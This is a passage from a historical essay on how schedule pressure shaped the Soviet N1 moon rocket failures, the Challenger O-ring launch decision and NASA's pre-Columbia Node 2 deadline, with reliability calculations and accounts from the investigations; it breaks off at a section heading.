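The government had another chance to address the problem in December 1966, when Ustinov called a meeting about the N1 while Mishin was on vacation. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the space industry's main research institute, brought charts of what a landing would cost and what the state could afford. He said a landing in 1968 was impossible and that, even with far more money, test flights could begin only in 1969 or, more likely, 1970. The extra money the N1 needed was five times the cost of all other Soviet space programs combined. He also wanted to spend much more on ground tests, which he expected to make the whole program cheaper.

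Ustinov and Keldysh were outraged. Ustinov asked Sergei Okhapkin, who was standing in for Mishin, what he thought. Okhapkin, sweating, promised that his bureau would meet the deadlines if it got help. Barmin agreed with Mozzhorin but kept quiet because nobody asked him.

Chertok, who heard about the meeting from Okhapkin and Mozzhorin, thinks that Ustinov and Keldysh exaggerated their anger and understood the situation well. If so, the warning reached Ustinov, the Party's senior official for space, but he could not easily repeat it to the Politburo without explaining why he had let things get so bad.

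Two months later the government set the first launch for the third quarter of 1967. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight*, nobody considered this date remotely realistic, even when leaders signed the decree. A military engineering school graduated its cadets two months early so they could staff the launch site. By summer a launch was so unlikely that their superiors let them go on vacation.

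### Why 30 engines could have been safe

Without the stand, engineers had to rely on tests of single engines. These tests had a serious weakness because the engines that flew had never been fired. Small explosive charges opened the propellant valves on Kuznetsov's engines, so an engine could not simply be reused after a test firing. The factory instead fired samples from each batch.

Writers on the N1 often say that the factory test-fired two engines from every batch of six. That figure is hard to confirm, but it illustrates how sampling can miss faulty engines. If one engine in a batch is faulty, 10 of the 15 possible pairs leave it out, so the test misses it two times in three. If two are faulty, the test misses both 40 percent of the time.

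A rocket with 30 engines can still be very reliable if it can keep flying after a few fail. Suppose each engine has a 99 percent chance of working, and failures are independent.

- The chance that all 30 work is 0.99 to the thirtieth power, or about 74 percent.
- The chance that exactly one fails is about 22.4 percent.
- The chance that exactly two fail is about 3.3 percent.

A rocket that can survive two failures therefore succeeds about 99.7 percent of the time. The N1's designers planned for engine failures in a similar way. When one engine failed, a control system would also shut down the engine opposite it to keep the thrust balanced, and RussianSpaceWeb reports that the first stage could still do its job with four engines off.

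On these assumptions, the chance of four failures in four launches is about one in eight billion. Poor engines alone would not explain the record. Even if each engine worked only 95 percent of the time, the rocket would succeed in about 81 percent of launches, and the chance of four failures in a row would be about one in 800.

The calculation wrongly assumes that engines fail independently. Engines in a cluster share wiring, fuel lines, vibration and heat, and one that explodes can destroy its neighbors. A common-cause failure is a single fault or event that disables several supposedly independent parts. Testing engines one at a time reveals almost nothing about such failures, but testing the whole stage together can expose them.

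### KORD, the system that shut down engines

The engine control system, KORD, measured the speed of each engine's pumps, the pressure in its combustion chamber, and the temperature and pressure in the gas generator that powered its pumps. If a reading suggested that an engine was about to explode, KORD was supposed to shut it down first.

Nikolai Pilyugin, who designed the rocket's guidance, refused to develop KORD. "God forbid that we shut down dozens of good engines," he said. Korolev gave the job to Chertok.

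Chertok saw two problems with KORD. It and the guidance system needed four or five hundredths of a second to stop an engine, which was too slow if the engine blew up in a few thousandths. KORD also had to be much more reliable than any single engine, because a mistake in it could affect all 30. In the conversation in which Korolev rejected the test stand, Chertok told him that firing a complete first stage would be a better way to check this. Korolev scowled and told him not to bring it up.

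### February 1969: 69 seconds

Before the first launch, Mozzhorin's institute used the failure records of 30 Soviet missiles and launchers to estimate the N1's chance of a fully successful flight. The result was barely above 1 percent, or 16 percent on the most optimistic assumptions. Mozzhorin thought that presenting these numbers would be political suicide, so he had his staff leave out every failure caused by poor quality control or mistakes in operation, which raised the estimate to 67 percent. There was little reason to exclude such failures, since the rocket's engines had never been fired.

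The State Commission met even the 67 percent figure with a "graveyard silence." Pilyugin said that nobody had the right to approve a rocket with such a high chance of failure, then suggested ignoring the statistics and relying on the chief designers' personal assurances. Most of the commission agreed. Mozzhorin also agreed, because his institute would no longer share the blame for a failure.

On 9 February General Kurushin, the head of the test range, told the State Commission that the rocket and its launch equipment had too many faults and argued against the launch. Sergei Afanasyev, the minister chairing the meeting, whom Beria had threatened over late rocket engines, called a break. During the break, Afanasyev, Mishin and others pressed Kurushin and his superiors until Marshal Krylov, the senior officer present, agreed to the launch on condition that engineers fixed the faults first. The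 test officers who had just finished checking the rocket did not get to sign its certificate.

The people who wanted to launch were concerned about the schedule, but they also needed a flight to learn how the whole rocket behaved, because there was no stand for testing it on the ground.

The N1 lifted off shortly after noon on 21 February. RussianSpaceWeb, drawing largely on Chertok, reconstructs the flight:

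1. About a third of a second after liftoff, electrical interference from the charges that opened the engine valves made KORD register a pump that was spinning too fast. It shut down a healthy engine and the one opposite.
2. At six seconds, vibration broke a thin pipe that measured gas pressure in another engine. At 25 seconds a fuel pipe broke, and kerosene sprayed into the tail.
3. By 55 seconds hot gas had set the kerosene on fire, and the flames burned through the insulation on power cables beside KORD's wiring.
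4. Current leaked into KORD's sensors. At 68.7 seconds it shut down all 28 remaining engines and sent the same command to the upper stages.

The rocket hit the steppe 52 kilometers away. KORD had done what Pilyugin feared, though the fire might have destroyed the rocket anyway. Kurushin had opposed the launch, but this account does not connect the faults he listed to the crash.

Many of the engineers were fairly cheerful because the rocket had flown for over a minute and produced a lot of data. Mishin attributed the failure to chance. Barmin told his colleagues that they could carry on as long as they didn't damage his launch pads.

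### July 1969: the launch pad

The second N1 flew on the night of 3 July 1969, a little over four months after the first, while Apollo 11 stood ready in Florida. It carried an uncrewed spacecraft meant for lunar orbit. Reaching that orbit would have suggested that the Soviet Union was still close behind.

The N1 rose about 200 meters. According to Lindroos, a piece of debris got into an engine's oxygen pump and the engine exploded, damaging other engines and vital controls. KORD, the engine control system, shut down the rest, and the rocket fell back with its tanks almost full. The escape system pulled the uncrewed spacecraft clear.

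The explosion destroyed one launch pad and badly damaged the other, 500 meters away. A young officer, Valery Menshikov, later described windows shattering 40 kilometers away and a 400-kilogram tank landing on a roof seven kilometers from the pad. Kamanin wrote in his diary that night that the failure had set the program back a year or a year and a half, but the next N1 did not fly for almost two years.

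The main argument for a cheaper version of Voskresensky's test had been that there were two pads, so engineers could use one as a test stand. This too would have put the pad at risk, but engineers can stop a test of a bolted-down stage when something goes wrong, whereas a rocket in flight falls if they switch off its engines.

### 1971, 1972 and the cancellation

The third N1 took off on 27 June 1971 with dummy spacecraft and failed after 50.1 seconds, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The N1 Moon rocket*. Engineers had by then stopped KORD from shutting down engines early in the flight, so that a failing rocket would clear the pad. Histories of the program generally attribute this failure to an interaction that nobody had predicted between the exhaust from the 30 engines and the air around the base, which made the rocket roll faster than its small control nozzles could correct. Engineers added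 steering engines for the next flight.

The fourth rocket, launched on 23 November 1972, failed after about 107 seconds, just seconds before it was due to drop its first stage. The usual explanation is that a planned shutdown of the six central engines sent a pressure surge through the propellant lines and started a fire. Kuznetsov's side disputed this, and the cause is less settled than the cause of the first flight's failure.

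A fifth N1 was nearly complete and due to fly at the end of 1974. Kuznetsov had developed new engines for it that workers could test-fire before installing, so they no longer had to rely on testing samples. The government canceled the whole lunar program in May 1974, before the new engines could be tested in flight. That year Glushko took over Korolev's old design bureau. He later built the kind of powerful kerosene engine that he had refused to build for the N1.

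### Haste and the other explanations

It helps to separate two failures. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon, and its moon rocket never worked.

The late start largely explains why the Soviet Union lost the moon race. Its government committed to a landing three years after Kennedy did, and the designers had no reasonably complete design until December 1964. Even with a reliable N1, the Soviet Union would probably have come second, since in early 1969 its landing spacecraft were still at least a year from carrying a crew. The late start could have contributed to the N1's explosions only by encouraging its builders to skip tests.

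Low funding explains more. The armed forces controlled much of the money for space and mostly thought the N1 was a waste of it. In 1965 the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told fellow officers that the country could not afford to fly to the Moon and would not do it. Lindroos says the government committed significant resources to the N1 only in February 1967, after a year in which NASA had spent almost $3 billion on Apollo. The N1 had the deadlines of a crash program without the money, so its managers had to save money, and they did so by testing less.

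The divided design bureaus made this worse by spreading scarce money over competing projects. Korolev's quarrel with Glushko also left him with an inexperienced engine designer and a first stage that badly needed an integrated test. Rivalry helps explain why Korolev didn't ask for the test stand, because Chelomey and Yangel were ready to argue that their rockets would cost less.

Korolev's death in January 1966 was probably the least important factor in the explosions. His successor, Mishin, had less authority and struggled to hold the program together, but Korolev had already chosen the engines and decided against building a test stand for the first stage.

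The remaining explanation is haste. A full firing on the ground would very likely have exposed the faults of the first flight, since the interference began at ignition and the pipes broke within 25 seconds. It might also have revealed the pressure surge usually blamed for the fourth failure. It probably would not have predicted the roll on the third flight, which depended on airflow past the moving rocket. It is doubtful that ground firing would have caught the cause of the second failure. NASA fired every Saturn V stage before flying it, but Soviet engineers could not have done the same without replacing all 30 engines, so a loose piece of debris in a particular rocket could have gone undetected even with a good test program.

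The strongest evidence against blaming the deadline comes from the period after Apollo 11, when the race was over and repairs to the launch site gave the program almost two years without a flight. Engineers used the time to test Kuznetsov's engines much harder, but nobody built a stand for testing the first stage. If time had been the main obstacle, they could have built one then. The deadline probably influenced Korolev's 1964 decision not to build one, but the program stuck to that decision for another decade because it lacked money and was used to testing rockets by launching them.

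## 1982 to 1986: the Shuttle launch rate and the Challenger decision

On the morning of 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing the six astronauts and one schoolteacher on board. The pressure to fly that day came from the launch rate, not from an anniversary or a race. NASA had promised to fly Shuttles far more often than it could, and a delay to one flight pushed back the ones behind it. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters had named the part that would fail and argued against launching. *Challenger* fits the usual story of overruled engineers better than the earlier accidents do, except that the officials with the authority to launch never heard the objection.

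### The promise of routine flight

NASA had always advertised the Shuttle as a way to make spaceflight routine and economical. Most of the vehicle was reusable, so the cost per flight would fall if NASA flew it more often. On 4 July 1982, the day the last test flight ended, President Reagan made the Shuttle the country's main launcher for military and civilian spacecraft. He said the program's first priority was to make the Shuttle fully operational and cost-effective.

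The Rogers Commission was the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. According to *Pressures on the System*, a chapter of its 1986 report, NASA once considered flying the Shuttle every week. By 1985 NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, which the commission thought it could not have achieved.

NASA chose the target of 24 flights a year, but it had political reasons for promising a high rate. In 1983 its head, James Beggs, argued that work on a space station could start at any time because the Shuttle was "now operational." He would have found it harder to ask for a new project while admitting that the Shuttle was still experimental.

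The promise meant NASA also had customers to please. When one satellite's owner asked for a later launch, NASA had to change the payloads on four flights. NASA also gave Shuttle seats to a senator and a congressman. When it added the congressman to a flight at short notice, it moved Gregory Jarvis, an engineer from the satellite builder Hughes, onto *Challenger*. Leonard Nicholson, a Shuttle manager at the Johnson center, said his staff complained about such late changes, but the political advantages outweighed their objections.

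### Borrowed parts and late data

By the end of 1985 NASA was short of parts. Of the roughly 300 parts that *Challenger* needed, workers took 45 from other Shuttles. Each swap meant doing the work twice and sending more people into crowded compartments, where they could leave a tool behind or step on a wire. NASA had received about 32,000 of the 50,000 spares it needed for 12 flights a year, and in October 1985 its $285.3 million request for spares was cut by $83.3 million. Horace Lamberth, the director of Shuttle engineering at Kennedy Space Center, thought the shortage would have brought the program "to our knees" in the spring of 1986.

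NASA's *Pre-Launch Activities Team Report* says overtime at Kennedy peaked at 15 percent in November 1985, and that managers expected the workload to fall by March. The Rogers Commission reported overtime of almost 28 percent in some departments and described contract employees working 72 hours a week or more. Both figures could be right if NASA's is an average across departments. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen from another Shuttle less than five minutes before its planned launch.

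There is no good evidence that tired workers or borrowed parts destroyed *Challenger*. Between 800 and 900 people reviewed the preparations for NASA and found no mistake that had directly contributed to the accident. NASA was investigating itself, but the main reviewers had not done the work they were checking.

The launch rate left NASA less time to learn from one flight before reviewing the next. NASA held *Challenger*'s main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that Shuttle's boosters and found that hot gas had eroded a seal in the same kind of joint that would fail on *Challenger*. The damage was relevant because the joint had been at only 58°F at launch, but the finding came too late for the formal review.

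Inspections could take much longer. After the Shuttle flight of 29 April 1985, engineers did not open the worst-damaged joint until 25 June, 57 days later. One more Shuttle had flown by then, and three would have flown at a rate of 24 flights a year.

### How the booster joint worked

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the Shuttle, and NASA recovered them from the sea and reused them. Morton Thiokol built their motors in Utah and shipped them to Florida by rail in segments. NASA had chosen the company in 1973 mainly for its low cost, although NASA's evaluators ranked it last of four bidders for design and development.

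Workers stacked the segments in Florida, so engineers called the connections between them field joints. Each booster had three. The lower edge of one segment fitted into a groove around the top of the next, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. A layer of putty was supposed to protect the rings from hot gas. The joint had very little time to seal:

1. The propellant ignited, and the pressure inside the motor rose to about 900 pounds per square inch (psi) in 0.6 seconds.
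2. The pressure pushed the primary O-ring into the gap and sealed it.
3. The casing bulged outwards, which bent the joint open and widened the gap.
4. The rubber had to spring outwards fast enough to stay in contact with the metal.

Thiokol thought the secondary ring could take over if the primary ring failed within the first 0.17 seconds. After that the chances fell, and after 0.33 seconds the metal had probably moved too far for the secondary ring to seal.

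Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, compared sealing a joint with it to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. In 1985 the company squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart at about the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F, the rings stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F they lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F they still had not regained it when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

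In a real motor, gas pressure helps push the primary ring into place, so these results mattered most for the secondary ring. They suggested that it was a poor backup even in warm weather, since 2.4 seconds is four times as long as ignition takes.

### Warnings and good test results

Engineers had doubted the joint since a 1977 test in which Thiokol filled a casing with high-pressure water and the joint opened instead of closing as expected. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, Leon Ray and John Miller, engineers at NASA's Marshall center, warned in 1978 that hot gas could leak and cause a catastrophe. A year later they called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable." Thiokol disagreed, and Marshall's managers kept the design.

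The managers had some evidence that the joint was safe. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in the Marshall center history *Power to Explore*, argues that they sincerely believed this because seven complete motors had fired on the ground without leaking. But these motors lay on their sides, and engineers had crawled through them to pack extra putty into any gaps. The engineers had also not tested the motors in extreme temperatures. Even integrated tests can mislead if engineers prepare the hardware more carefully than they will for flight.

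In 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules did not allow such a part, so headquarters granted a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two Shuttle managers later said the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied it.

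### Erosion, a launch constraint and six waivers

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, when it eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring in a field joint. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory, so managers accepted the risk with a margin of about 5 percent. A later test suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

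One of the safety checks was making the problem worse. Technicians pumped air between the rings to check that they sealed, and in early 1984 NASA raised the pressure for field joints to 200 psi. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could then shoot through the holes at the rings. The commission's flight table shows field-joint damage on one of the first eight flights whose boosters NASA recovered, and on six of the next 15. Thiokol and Marshall understood this side effect but thought the stronger test was worth it.

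The launch of January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F. Soot got past the primary O-rings in two field joints. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperatures made this more likely but that the condition was "acceptable." Thiokol's 18-page analysis became a single chart for NASA's top review, with no mention of temperature.

In June 1985 engineers opened a nozzle joint from the April flight and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, far more than the predicted maximum, and had also eroded the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded in July with a launch constraint, which required his team to resolve the problem or explain why flying was still safe, but he then waived it for six flights in a row.

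Mulloy told the commission that he had understood a constraint as a duty to look at the latest evidence before each flight. This one formally covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why such a bad prediction for that joint had not made him doubt the prediction for the field joints. He answered that the nozzle's leak test had been too weak to reveal a bad ring, and that the field joints already had the stronger test.

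The constraint disappeared from the records just before the accident. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the idea, but Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January, so *Challenger* flew without a recorded waiver.

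Thiokol's engineers grew more alarmed. In a memo of 31 July, Boisjoly warned his vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew. The company set up a task force in August, but its members struggled to get help from other departments. Robert Ebeling, a manager on the task force, began an October report with the word "HELP!" He later told colleagues that Thiokol should not ship any more motors until it had fixed the joint, but admitted he had not told "the right people."

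### Thiokol advises against the launch

At 12:36 p.m. on 27 January 1986, NASA called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties overnight. At about 1 p.m. Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor at Marshall, asked a Thiokol representative whether the company had concerns about the cold. His question reached Utah, where Ebeling gathered the engineers. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* uses their testimony to reconstruct what followed.

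Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, relayed a forecast of 26°F for the planned launch at 9:38 the next morning. He told his colleagues that the engineers, not the program managers, should make this decision. In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or later. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, proposed warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle program. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, understood only that Thiokol had raised some questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

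The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold would make the O-rings seal more slowly, and pointed to the jet-black soot that had passed a seal on the January 1985 flight. Someone objected that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much more of it, but when the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data. Lund then presented Thiokol's conclusion that NASA should not launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

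George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy argued that Thiokol's data did not change the reasons for accepting the joint, and he objected to creating a new launch rule the night before a flight. By his own account, he may have said that such a rule could prevent a launch until April, but he thought only the people with him in Florida heard him.

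The April remark is the best evidence that the launch rate affected the decision, because a temperature limit would have threatened every winter's schedule. But a 53°F limit would not have stopped any of the 24 earlier flights, since none had been colder. NASA's managers could also accept delays. They had just called off a launch because of wind, and the previous flight had slipped from 18 December to 12 January. The managers seem to have found it easier to obey an existing limit than to add a new one.

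### The private caucus

Joe Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster program, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol's group in Utah muted its line for about half an hour.

Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. The managers were reassured by the test in which an O-ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing, and by the backup ring, which would be in position at ignition. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, tried to explain the danger with a sketch, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of launching.

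Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position and agreed with Mason, Kilminster and a fourth executive to recommend the launch. Mason and Lund later described the discussion as calm and said the evidence could support either view.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald had argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida during the break and argued with them again after the call. He told them he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if something went wrong.

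### How the engineers came to have to prove the danger

The burden of proof shifted to Thiokol's engineers that night, though nobody said so. *Challenger* had passed its formal reviews, and NASA had no minimum temperature for the joint, so the Marshall managers treated launching as the default and asked for evidence strong enough to justify a delay. Lund said he noticed the shift only days later.

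The engineers could not have met that standard. No Shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F, so they could say only that the risk at lower temperatures was unknown and probably higher. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that even a perfect forecast of how the joints would perform would not have proved that the seals failed in the cold, because five of *Challenger*'s six field joints held.

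McDonald had a stronger argument than the 53°F limit in Thiokol's formal recommendation, because his relied on an existing requirement. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for 40°F and above. Mulloy replied that this requirement applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was about 55°F. McDonald called this interpretation "asinine," since so much propellant would hardly cool overnight however cold the air was. He could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F.

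The burden of proof shifted again the next morning, with different people involved. Ice covered much of the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the Shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. Aldrich's own engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the vehicle, and he decided to continue. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous but said NASA again seemed to require proof that launching was unsafe. Ice did not cause the accident, but this second shift suggests that the problem went beyond Mulloy and Hardy.

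### Why the senior officials did not know

Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. They discussed rough seas, which could prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the seal question belonged at his level and that Thiokol had resolved it. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, about the seal question. Lucas, who was not in the launch approval chain, saw Kilminster's signed recommendation and took the matter no further.

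Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and head of space flight Jesse Moore all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Moore and Aldrich had not known about the launch constraint either. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had heard about the 53°F limit. He had an obvious reason to say so after the accident, but Mulloy's and Reinartz's accounts support the claim that nobody told him.

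Managers at Thiokol and Marshall overrode the engineers' objection and then kept it from reaching more senior officials. Hardy had promised not to launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company could have stopped the launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol withdrew its objection to accommodate a major customer. Engineers therefore needed a way to reach Aldrich or Moore without relying on managers who had a contract to protect.

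Early that morning, a team inspecting the ice had measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. NASA had no limit for these temperatures, so the team did not report them. *Challenger* lifted off at 11:38 a.m. with its joints at about 31°F, by the commission's estimate. The lowest field joint on the right booster leaked almost at once, and the escaping gas eventually caused the main fuel tank to rupture.

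### What the engineers' charts left out

The engineers had much stronger evidence than they showed. Their charts covered flights with damaged O-rings, so the people on the call compared those flights with each other. Field joints had suffered damage at 53°F, but also at 75°F, with no obvious pattern in between. Boisjoly could only argue from the amount and color of the soot.

Comparing the damaged flights with the undamaged ones would have revealed the link between cold and joint damage. Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in a field joint, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The Rogers Commission says three of 20, apparently because it counted a flight whose boosters sank.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven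 damaged ones would be about one in 250.

The stronger leak test might explain part of this, since every cold flight had it. But among the 15 flights with that test, damage occurred on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four cold flights would be about one in 90. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the results. Thiokol's engineers had suspected temperature before the accident, however, and they needed only a list of flights to test the idea. They had one afternoon to prepare, but Thiokol and Marshall could have made the comparison at any time in the year since the coldest flight.

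### The 1989 risk estimate

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what the earlier flights could have predicted. The 23 flights had 138 primary O-rings in their field joints, six on each, and nine of these rings had suffered heat damage. The authors used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. In its simplest version, their model gives the probability *p* that a ring suffers damage at temperature *T*, in degrees Fahrenheit:

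ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*T*

At 60°F, each ring's probability of damage, *p*, is about 14 percent, so the expected number of damaged rings is about 0.8 out of six. At 31°F, *p* is about 82 percent and the expected number is nearly five.

Most damaged rings still seal, so to estimate the risk of losing the Shuttle, the authors also considered how often damage let gas past the primary ring, how often that gas eroded the secondary ring, and how often the secondary ring would then fail. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F and at least a 2 percent chance at 60°F.

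The 13 percent figure is uncertain because it extends the model to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight and relies on few examples of the later steps toward disaster. It was also calculated with knowledge of which joint had failed. Even so, it uses data from before the accident, and it would have to be too high by a huge factor for the launch to look sensible.

Waiting for 60°F would have reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points, or one chance in nine of killing seven people. The wait would probably have been short, since forecasters had predicted temperatures in the mid-sixties only a few days earlier. Even a manager who cared only about the schedule should have waited. The accident stopped Shuttle flights for 32 months, so an 11 percent risk of it amounted to an expected delay of about three and a half months. On these figures, even waiting until April would have been better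 for the launch rate than flying that morning. Nobody knew how long a halt would last, but an 11 percent risk of even a one-year halt would have justified waiting over a month.

### Two inquiries into the pressure

After the accident, rumors spread that the White House had wanted *Challenger* in orbit for Reagan's State of the Union address. The Rogers Commission questioned under oath everyone with a major role in the launch decision, and all of them denied any outside pressure. The commission found no plan for the crew to speak to Reagan during the address, and NASA did not schedule such broadcasts in the first 48 hours of a flight. It concluded that NASA officials had made the decision without outside intervention.

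The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) nevertheless blames Congress and the Administration for helping to create the pressure. Both had led NASA to believe that it must soon provide reliable flights at competitive prices. In the committee's view, the drive for 24 flights a year directly contributed to unsafe launches. This finding is more credible because the committee oversaw NASA and had approved its funding, so it was partly criticizing itself.

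These conclusions are compatible because the commission was looking for someone who had interfered with one launch, while the committee was looking at years of policy. Mulloy did not need a call from Washington to know that NASA had 15 flights planned that year.

The inquiries disagree more about why NASA kept using the joint. The Rogers Commission emphasized poor communication. The House committee thought the main problem was years of poor technical decisions by people who had the information. Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the damage in August 1985, and even the commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Headquarters did not ground the fleet. But the briefing's conclusions did not mention cold, and headquarters did not hear about the 27 January objection, so better communication might still have stopped *Challenger*'s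 launch.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that managers and engineers followed NASA's procedures, and that managers did not knowingly break the rules to protect the schedule. They analyzed each new sign of damage and concluded that it was acceptable, until damage that had once alarmed them seemed normal. She calls this the "normalization of deviance," and investigators saw a similar pattern after NASA lost *Columbia* in 2003. Her account explains well why honest people trusted a bad joint and why Thiokol's own engineers had recommended earlier flights, but it is less convincing about the night before the launch. No earlier flight had made 31°F seem normal, and Lund and Boisjoly testified that having to prove a launch unsafe was the opposite of normal practice. The schedule also influenced what managers came to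 accept, since treating the damage as unacceptable would have meant grounding the Shuttle.

### The 32-month halt

More time would very likely have prevented this accident, though that is much harder to say of the R-16 or Apollo 1 accidents. Engineers knew which part was dangerous, and by August 1985 Thiokol had listed 43 possible designs for a better field joint. The House committee found that there had been enough time to redesign and replace the joints before January 1986, but that NASA had put schedules and costs ahead of safety. NASA had chosen a 27-month program of repairs and kept flying in the meantime.

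After the accident, engineers redesigned the joint so that it opened much less, and added a third O-ring and heaters. NASA hoped to fly again by the middle of 1987 but postponed the launch. The House committee welcomed the delay because it took some pressure off the people doing the work. *Discovery* took off on 29 September 1988. If NASA had grounded the fleet in August 1985 and taken the full 27 months to repair the joint, the Shuttle could have been flying again by November 1987, ten months before *Discovery*'s launch.

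## 2003 to 2026: deadlines at NASA after Challenger

On 1 February 2003 the Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning from orbit, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation had damaged its left wing during launch. NASA had had 17 years to learn from *Challenger*, but its managers were again working to a date that mattered mainly for political reasons. In 2024 the agency handled a faulty spacecraft better, though only after a long and bitter argument. It is now preparing to land astronauts on the Moon by a date that a president set.

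### What NASA changed after 1986

After *Challenger*, NASA moved Shuttle management from Houston to its headquarters in Washington, hoping problems would no longer get stuck at the field centers. It also set up a safety office at headquarters. The Rogers Commission had wanted this office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA let each center keep its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director.

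Managers stopped calling the Shuttle operational. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), they kept planning as if they could launch it on or near any date they picked. Without the Soviet Union as a rival, NASA could not get budget increases in the 1990s, and the Shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors.

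### 19 February 2004

*Columbia*'s workforce was worried about the date of a different Shuttle flight, which was due to launch Node 2 on 19 February 2004. Node 2 was a section of the International Space Station that would complete the core of the station's American part.

By 2001 the station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. To save money, a task force recommended no more than four Shuttle flights to the station a year. Planners rearranged the flights to fit and scheduled the launch of Node 2 for 19 February. The date was realistic then, and managers assumed they could move it if they had a good reason.

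The deadline became much harder to move once it was the test of NASA's credibility. If NASA missed it, the agency risked losing support for expanding the space station further. Sean O'Keefe, who took over NASA to carry out the recovery plan, had proposed that plan himself as deputy director of the White House budget office, so he had a personal stake in showing that it worked.

The Shuttle and station managers briefed O'Keefe every month, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with the schedule margin left before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. Employees found it funny because they didn't believe the date, but they understood what headquarters cared about.

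The schedule margin disappeared during 2002. Technical problems grounded the whole Shuttle fleet that summer, and because the station flights had to go in a fixed order, each delay pushed back the later flights. One worker told the Board that a one-week slip could grow into a couple of months. To recover time, managers cut some tests and structural inspections, ran more jobs in parallel, scheduled work over the holidays and planned a third shift. They also decided to refit *Columbia* for station flights immediately after its research mission in January 2003.

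In December 2002 the program managers told O'Keefe that Node 2 would most probably launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004. The official target stayed at 19 February, and NASA was taking on extra risk to meet it.

When the Board asked whether there had been undue pressure to meet the date, several senior managers gave a definite no. The workforce disagreed, and the Board sided with them. Harold Gehman, the admiral who chaired the Board, said more bluntly that every manager "to a person" denied the pressure and every worker reported it, in remarks quoted in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003).

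The managers may have been sincere. They asked people to look for spare days and praised them for each one they found, and nobody wanted to be the first to say that the date was impossible. A manager in that position keeps hearing good news and may never give an order that feels like pressure.

### Two pieces of foam

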